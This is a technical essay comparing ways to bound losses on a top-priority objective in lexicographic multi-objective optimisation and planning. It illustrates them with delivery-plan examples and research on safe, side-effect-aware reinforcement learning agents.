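A company may want a guarantee that its top-priority rule never loses more than a stated amount, however many objectives rank below it. At least five designs guarantee this, apart from solver gaps and estimation errors. They differ mainly in how much room they leave for the lower objectives, and the four delivery plans show some of these differences. P, Q, R and S have injury scores of 100, 110, 120 and 130. Q has 30 points less lateness than P, R uses 40 points less energy than Q, and S costs 50 points less than R. The plans are otherwise equal.

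### No tolerance at the top

The company can set the tolerance on injuries to zero and allow tolerances only on lower-priority objectives, so that the top objective loses nothing. The company chooses P whatever the other tolerances are, because no other plan has an injury score as low as 100.

This design is more useful when many options tie on the top objective. Suppose the company adds a top level, the number of trips by unlicensed drivers, and all four plans have zero such trips. Injuries move down to level 2 and keep a tolerance of 10, so the company chooses Q.

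Giving the top level zero tolerance also protects one more level below it. The admissible set after the first stage is then the same as under strict order, so the remaining levels behave like a new ranking that starts at level 2. Levels 2 and 3 can each lose at most their own tolerance compared with the strict solution, and unlimited losses are possible only from level 4 down.

A weighted sum can sometimes replace the stages. In a linear problem with $k$ objectives, the company can minimise

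$$N^{k-1} f_1 + N^{k-2} f_2 + \dots + f_k,$$

and a large enough $N$ gives exactly the strict solutions. Sugishita and Carvalho (2025), in *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems*, prove how large $N$ has to be when all the coefficients are whole numbers. It is enough to take three times the product of two quantities. One is the largest determinant, ignoring sign, of any square block of the constraint matrix. The other is the largest sum of absolute coefficients in any objective. Earlier formulas also depended on the amounts available, such as the number of staff hours, but this one doesn't.

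In the van example, the company wants as many maintenance hours $m$ as possible and then as few late parcels as possible. With whole-number coefficients, it minimises $-m$ and then $-4d$, where $d$ is the number of delivery hours. Every determinant is −1, 0 or 1, and the larger coefficient sum is 4, so $N = 12$ is enough. The weighted sum is $-12m - 4d$, which makes an hour of maintenance worth three hours of deliveries, so all 40 hours go to maintenance. The same weights would work with 20 or 45 hours available. If the hours had to be whole numbers, Sugishita and Carvalho's formula would also multiply by the number of variables, giving $N = 24$.

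For curved problems there may be no weight that works, or the weight may be too large for a computer to handle well. Lai, Fiaschi and Cococcioni (2020), in *Solving Mixed Pareto-Lexicographic Multi-Objective Optimization Problems*, warn that very large weights make algorithms less numerically stable. For example, if $N$ is a million, the delivery company's four weights run from 1 for cost to $10^{18}$ for injuries, and the weighted sum for plan P is about $10^{20}$. Standard double-precision numbers of that size are 16,384 apart, so rounding erases a 50-point difference in cost.

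Lai and colleagues avoid this with infinitesimals, numbers that are positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number. They use a system built on an infinite unit called Grossone. If $G$ stands for that unit, the loss of plan P is

$$100 + 50G^{-1} + 50G^{-2} + 50G^{-3}.$$

No finite reduction in lateness can make up for any finite increase in injuries, because lateness is multiplied by the infinitesimal $G^{-1}$. A program can store the four coefficients separately, so rounding doesn't erase any of them. Lai and colleagues built the method into two evolutionary algorithms, which improve a population of candidate solutions. They report that it generally found more and better solutions than standard approaches.

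In *Lexicographic Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and colleagues aim for the same strict order with learning agents. The company still gets plan P whichever technique it uses.

### A fixed reference at every stage

The second design gives the top objective a tolerance and never moves the reference. Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein (2015) turned this into an algorithm for planning problems, which Miura and colleagues restate for an agent that has to reach a goal while incurring several kinds of cost:

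1. Find the lowest expected total of the first cost, starting from the agent's initial situation. Call it $V_1^*$, and set the limit $V_1^* + \delta_1$.
2. Find the policy with the lowest expected second cost among those within the first limit. Call its value $V_2^*$, and add the limit $V_2^* + \delta_2$.
3. Continue in the same way, keeping every earlier limit, and return the policy from the last stage.

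Each stage is a linear programme whose variables are the expected numbers of times the agent takes each action in each situation. The expected total cost is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the cost of the action, so each limit adds only one linear constraint.

The top cost can't exceed $V_1^* + \delta_1$, however many stages there are. Every stage also has at least one policy to choose, because the policy from the previous stage satisfies all its limits. Miura and colleagues count this as an advantage over limits that a designer fixes in advance, which may be impossible to meet. They prove that some optimal policy is certain to reach the goal if at least one policy is certain to reach it and every policy that might not reach it has an infinite first cost.

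As before, the delivery company gets plan Q with a tolerance of 10 and plan S with a tolerance of 30.

The limit covers only the expected total loss from the starting point. Suppose the agent reaches a junction on one trip in 100 where it can save time by accepting a top-level loss of 1,000. The average loss per trip is 10, so a tolerance of 10 permits this choice, even though the loss at the junction is 100 times the tolerance.

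### A limit on each decision

Wray and colleagues limit the total loss from every situation, not only the first. Their local rule lets each decision lose at most $\eta = (1-\gamma)\delta$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\delta$ is the total tolerance. From any situation, these losses add up to at most $\eta/(1-\gamma) = \delta$. At the junction, an agent with a total tolerance of 10 could not accept a loss of 1,000. *Multiobjective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences* also gives bounds on slack, for agents that can't observe their situation with certainty.

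The local rule can leave most of the tolerance unused. In the earlier example with $\gamma = 0.95$ and a total tolerance of 10, it ruled out a single detour that loses 2. Suppose this detour is the only useful one and would avoid a loss of $L$ on the second objective. A policy that takes it stays well within the total tolerance and does better by $L$ on the second objective. Because $L$ can be any size, solutions under the local rule can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy within the same total, as Pineda and colleagues found. The designer would have to raise the total tolerance to 40 to permit the detour.

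Wray and colleagues describe their bound as a worst case and say that designers can relax it in practice. But any increase in $\eta$ raises the guaranteed limit in proportion.

Miura and colleagues compared the two approaches on problems without discounting, where $\gamma$ is effectively 1 and the formula would give the local method no tolerance. They instead let the local method lose as much at each decision as the fixed-reference method could lose in total, so the total limit was the stricter of the two. In a search-and-rescue problem that ranks time above fuel, the local method's results changed abruptly as the tolerance grew, while the fixed-reference method gave a finer balance between time and fuel.

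The results on three simulated racetracks were less clear. On an empty track, the local method failed to give up any time for smoother or safer driving, but its smoothness and safety scores did not differ significantly from those of the fixed-reference method. On the other two tracks, the two methods scored similarly, though the local method's scores fluctuated more. The fixed-reference method therefore behaved more steadily, but the experiment did not show the arbitrarily large losses that theory allows.

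Planning with a fixed reference can be slow because the basic linear programme includes every possible situation. Miura and colleagues reduced the work with heuristic search, which uses estimates of the remaining cost to examine only the situations that promising policies might reach. The table gives their figures for one version of the search, with a tolerance of 1 on each higher objective.

| Problem | Basic method, seconds | Basic method, situations | Search, seconds | Search, situations |
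|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty racetrack | 813 | 74,636 | 26 | 3,429 |
| Second racetrack | 142 | 61,862 | 48 | 3,803 |
| Third racetrack | 85 | 14,270 | 81 | 7,818 |
| Hybrid car, Amherst to Northampton | 195 | 34,777 | 68 | 2,605 |
| Hybrid car, Northampton to Holyoke | 84 | 34,945 | 41 | 2,241 |

The search helped little on the third racetrack, where it had to examine more than half of the situations. On a set of 30 larger search-and-rescue problems, the basic method solved none within an hour and 2 gigabytes of memory, while this version of the search solved 26.

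These figures apply to policies that may choose actions at random. Finding the best deterministic policy is hard even with one limit, and *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a proof that with two limits, finding any deterministic policy that satisfies both is NP-hard. A fixed reference removes only the second difficulty, because the previous stage supplies a policy that satisfies the limits.

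### One budget shared among the stages

A company can also set a total budget $\Delta$ for the top objective and give each stage a share of it. If stage two gets $\Delta/2$, stage three gets $\Delta/4$ and so on, the total stays below $\Delta$ even with a moving reference. After $k$ levels,

$$f_1(x_k) \le z_1 + \frac{\Delta}{2} + \frac{\Delta}{4} + \dots + \frac{\Delta}{2^{k-1}} = z_1 + \Delta\left(1 - \frac{1}{2^{k-1}}\right) < z_1 + \Delta.$$

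The company doesn't need to know in advance how many stages there will be. It could apply the same rule to its yearly reviews, allowing half the budget in the first year and half the previous year's share in each later year. Some of the budget would remain even after a hundred reviews, whereas a constant tolerance of 10 could add 1,000 points to the injury score over the same number of reviews.

However, the shares soon become too small to use. With a budget of 10, stage two may add only 5 points, so the company has to keep P. With a budget of 30, it moves to Q at stage two, but stage three may add only 7.5 points, and R needs another 10. The company stays with Q and leaves 20 points unused.

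The company can carry unused shares forward by measuring each limit from the best injury score and raising the limit at each stage. With a budget of 30, the limits are 115 at stage two, 122.5 at stage three and 126.25 at stage four. The company chooses Q on lateness, then R on energy use, and the limits still exclude S.

With a fixed reference, a tolerance of $\Delta$ would give the same guarantee more simply. Dividing the budget is still useful because the second objective may otherwise use up all of it. In the van example with three objectives, a tolerance of 5 breakdowns freed 10 hours, all of which went to deliveries. Splitting the budget equally between the second and third objectives would give each 5 hours.

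| Rule for the tolerance of 5 breakdowns | Breakdowns | Late parcels | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available in full to the second objective | 10 | 80 | 50 |
| Half for each lower objective | 10 | 100 | 25 |

Relative shares need more care because they compound. Suppose a company wants to limit the total loss to 10% and allows 5% of the latest value at stage two, 2.5% at stage three, and so on, halving the share each time. The total allowed loss slightly exceeds 10% by the sixth share and approaches about 10.3%. The company can avoid this by calculating 10% of the best value once and dividing that fixed amount among the stages.

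*Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints* (2022) attaches a tolerance, which it also calls a budget, to each link between a higher objective and a lower one. This lets a designer limit how much each lower objective may reduce performance on the top one. But if several lower objectives can each use their own tolerance in the same policy, the designer still has to choose tolerances that keep the total loss on the top objective acceptable.

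### Double limits and hard thresholds

The fourth design sets more than one kind of limit on the top objective and requires every option to meet them all:

$$f_1(x) \le \min\{z_1 + \delta,\; (1+\rho)z_1,\; T\},$$

where $z_1$ is positive and $T$ is a hard threshold that doesn't depend on the best value. With tolerances of 10 points and 10%, both limits are 110 and the company chooses Q. Raising the absolute tolerance to 30 changes nothing, since the relative limit still excludes R. A hard threshold of 105 would leave only P.

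Only the threshold limits the harm itself, but sometimes no option meets it. With a threshold of 95, the company would have to reject all four plans.

The designer therefore has to decide what the agent does when no policy meets the threshold. One option is for it to pick the policy that misses by least, though the guarantee is then weaker. *Chance-Constrained Control with Lexicographic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) does this by giving every policy that meets the threshold a score equal to the threshold, and every other policy its actual value. Policies that meet the threshold then tie, and the rest are ranked by how close they come, as in goal programming.

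The other option is to stop or ask a person. Stopping works only if it is acceptable under the top rule. A delivery company can leave its vans in the depot, but a car travelling at high speed can't safely stop at once.

The possibility of doing nothing also affects the other designs. Suppose the company adds a plan N with no deliveries, no injuries and a lateness of 1,000. The best injury score falls from 100 to 0. With an absolute tolerance of 10, or with a relative tolerance, only N qualifies, and the company has to close. But with a threshold of 110 and no other limit, N, P and Q all qualify, and the company chooses Q for its low lateness. A company that measures tolerances from the best value should therefore calculate that value only among plans that make the deliveries.

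A threshold can apply to the average across starting points or to each one separately. *Chance-Constrained Control with Lexicographic Deep Reinforcement Learning* checks each possible starting situation and calls this approach conservative. Suppose 90% of trips start from a depot where the risk of an accident is 0.5%, and the rest start from a depot on a steep hill where it is 3%. The average risk is 0.75%, which meets a threshold of 1%, but the risk from the hill depot exceeds it. People who live near the hill depot might prefer a separate check for each depot, even if it rules out a faster plan for the company.

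### Limits measured from the strict solution

All four designs so far cap the loss of the top objective, but designs 2, 3 and 4 can still lead to a very large loss at the third level. To prevent this, the company can first find the strict solution $x^0$, then limit every objective relative to it:

$$B = \{x : f_i(x) \le f_i(x^0) + \delta_i \ \text{ for every } i\}.$$

Next, it minimises $f_2$ over $B$, then $f_3$ among the options that tie, and so on. (It skips $f_1$ in this second round, because starting with $f_1$ would lead straight back to the strict solution.)

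The set $B$ is never empty, because $x^0$ meets every limit. Every option in $B$ loses at most $\delta_i$ at level $i$, so the final choice does too, however many levels there are. The company can add tolerances between the lower objectives in the second round without exceeding these limits, because those stages only remove options from $B$.

The strict solution among the delivery plans is P. With a tolerance of 10 on injuries and none on the other objectives, P and Q are in $B$, and the company chooses Q. With a tolerance of 30 on injuries, all four plans are in $B$, and the company chooses S. An ordinary fixed reference gives the same results, because no plan does worse than P on any lower objective.

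In the example, plan A scores 0 on injuries, 10 on lateness and 0 on energy, and plan B scores 1, 0 and 100. With a tolerance of 1 on each objective, an ordinary fixed reference leads to plan B. But limits measured from A are 1, 11 and 1, which exclude B because of its energy score. The company keeps A and misses the chance to reduce lateness by 10 points.

This design also prevents the extreme result in the curved set from Abernethy and colleagues, where higher scores are better and the strict solution is (0, 0, 1). With a tolerance of 0.0001 on each of the first two scores, the ordinary method lets the third fall to about 0.02. If no score may be more than 0.0001 below its strict value, the constraint on the set becomes

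$$x_2^2 \le 0.0001 \times 0.0001,$$

so the second score can rise to 0.0001 at most. The ordinary method achieves at least 0.0099. The third score therefore stays at 0.9999 or above, but the second gains only about a hundredth as much as before.

Galhotra and colleagues' factors for sorting items into groups are a relative version of these limits. Khachaturov's unranked method is similar, but it starts from any acceptable option instead of the strict solution.

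The company has to solve the problem twice, and each round may take several stages. If the solver stops early in the first round, the company can use the solution it has as $x^0$. The set $B$ still contains that solution, so the second round remains feasible, but any loss in the first round is added to the loss that the tolerance allows. The company must also choose a tolerance for every level, including objectives it may not have thought worth protecting. Very tight limits on these could leave the second objective little room to improve, which would defeat the purpose of the tolerance at the top.

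### Rankings in AI safety

Researchers have proposed ranking the objectives of AI systems that should respect some rules before pursuing other goals. In each proposal, it matters which objective ranks first and what limits its loss.

In *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) rank the agent's task above avoiding side effects and calculate the tolerance, both as in their later paper. Because the tolerance applies to the task, it limits how much performance the agent may give up to avoid harm, but not the harm itself.

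In their test problem, an agent crosses a grid with puddles. A fast move costs 1 and a slow move costs 2. A fast move through a puddle splashes water, which incurs a penalty of 10 if pedestrians are nearby and 5 otherwise. Suppose the quickest route crosses three puddles, one of them near pedestrians, with no way around. Without discounting, the agent needs a tolerance of 3 to slow down at all three. With a tolerance of 2, it slows down near the pedestrians and at one other puddle, and splashes through the third. With no tolerance, it splashes through all three, for a total penalty of 20. With 100 puddles and a tolerance of 2, it would splash through 98.

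Saisubramanian and colleagues let the user set the tolerance if the calculated value is more than the user will accept, or if the agent can't avoid side effects entirely. In both cases, some harm remains, and the design doesn't cap it. The agent also has to learn which actions are harmful, for instance by asking a person to approve or reject them. In one version, the person rejects only actions with severe side effects. The agent then gives mild splashing a penalty of zero, so it has no reason to use any of its tolerance to prevent it.

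This ranking suits a robot whose side effects are only a nuisance. If they include injuries, a designer who wants to cap them has to rank side effects first or give them a hard threshold.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* puts safety at the top with no tolerance. It starts from an axiom called Safety First, which concerns an outcome so bad that no chance of it is acceptable. Let $o^\dagger$ be that outcome, and let $p$ and $q$ be any two gambles with only safe outcomes. For every probability $\varepsilon$ above zero, the axiom requires

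$$\varepsilon o^\dagger + (1-\varepsilon)p \prec q,$$

where $\prec$ means "is worse than". Even the least attractive safe gamble is therefore better than the most attractive one with a tiny chance of disaster. Together with standard axioms of rational choice, this leads to a ranking with two levels. The agent first maximises the probability of safety, and then the expected value of the outcome if it stays safe.

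In the paper's illustration, an agent has four steps to move between coloured states, and leaving some of them carries a 10% chance of an unsafe outcome. From the green state, the agent goes left because it is safer, even though this means giving up a high reward on the right. From the red state, left and right are equally safe, so it goes right for the reward.

The axiom rules out any tolerance on the probability of disaster, so the top level loses nothing. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* proves that, under the axiom and a condition like discounting, one deterministic policy is optimal from every starting point. Adding a tolerance to the safety level turns it into a limit and removes this guarantee. The best policy may then have to choose at random and may depend on where the agent starts.

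This design has the usual disadvantage of strict order. If one policy has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster and another has a chance of 1.1 in a million, the agent must choose the first, even if it achieves almost nothing. The paper accepts that objectives nobody can trade off "may be less common in practice". It suggests using such a ranking to keep an AI system inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the system can affect. If several policies are equally certain to keep the system inside, the choice between them can then depend on how useful they make it.

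Some proposals change the ranking from place to place. Wray and colleagues rank self-driving roads first, with no tolerance, if the driver is tired, and travel time first if the driver is alert. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) extends this idea to a car that passes through several kinds of area. The car ranks pedestrian safety first in a busy urban area and travel time first on a highway, because there are usually no pedestrians there. In a construction zone, it ranks avoiding uneven surfaces above pedestrian safety.

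The definition has no tolerances, so the car applies a strict ranking in each area. But safety ranks first in only one of the three areas. On the highway, it matters only between equally fast options, and nothing limits the risk to a pedestrian there. The car may also misidentify the area, since the method can infer the type of area from a small number of expert demonstrations. If it mistakes a busy street for a highway, it no longer ranks pedestrian safety first.

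A strict ranking in each area doesn't guarantee the best result for the whole trip. Rustagi and colleagues first compute a policy for each ranking as if it applied everywhere, then combine the policies. If the combined policy can't reach the goal from some situation, they recalculate the policies for lower-priority areas. The first calculation for the urban area therefore assumes that the car will keep putting safety first after it leaves, even though it may turn onto a highway and put speed first. A hard threshold on pedestrian risk for the whole trip would cap the loss regardless of the local rankings.

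### Choosing and combining designs

A company can combine several of these designs, for example by limiting every level relative to the strict solution and adding a hard threshold on injuries. If the strict solution meets the threshold, at least one option remains. If it doesn't, no option can, so the company would know before the second round whether it had to stop. It could also divide the injury tolerance between the lower objectives, so that lateness can't use all of it.

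The table compares the separate designs on the four delivery plans, with no tolerance on the lower objectives. The fourth design has no hard threshold, and its relative tolerance is 10% in the first case and 30% in the second.

| Design | Most the top objective can lose | Choice with 10 points | Choice with 30 points | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tolerance at the top | 0 | P | P | Lower objectives may never count |
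| Fixed reference | $\delta_1$ | Q | S | Third level can lose any amount |
| Halving budget, moving reference | Less than $\Delta$ | P | Q | Later shares may be too small to use |
| Halving budget, unused shares carried forward | Less than $\Delta$ | P | R | Company must keep the original reference |
| Stricter of absolute and relative limits | The smaller of $\delta$ and $\rho z_1$ | Q | S | No room if the best value is zero |
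| Limits from the strict solution | $\delta_1$ | Q | S | Smaller gains at level 2, and two rounds of solving |
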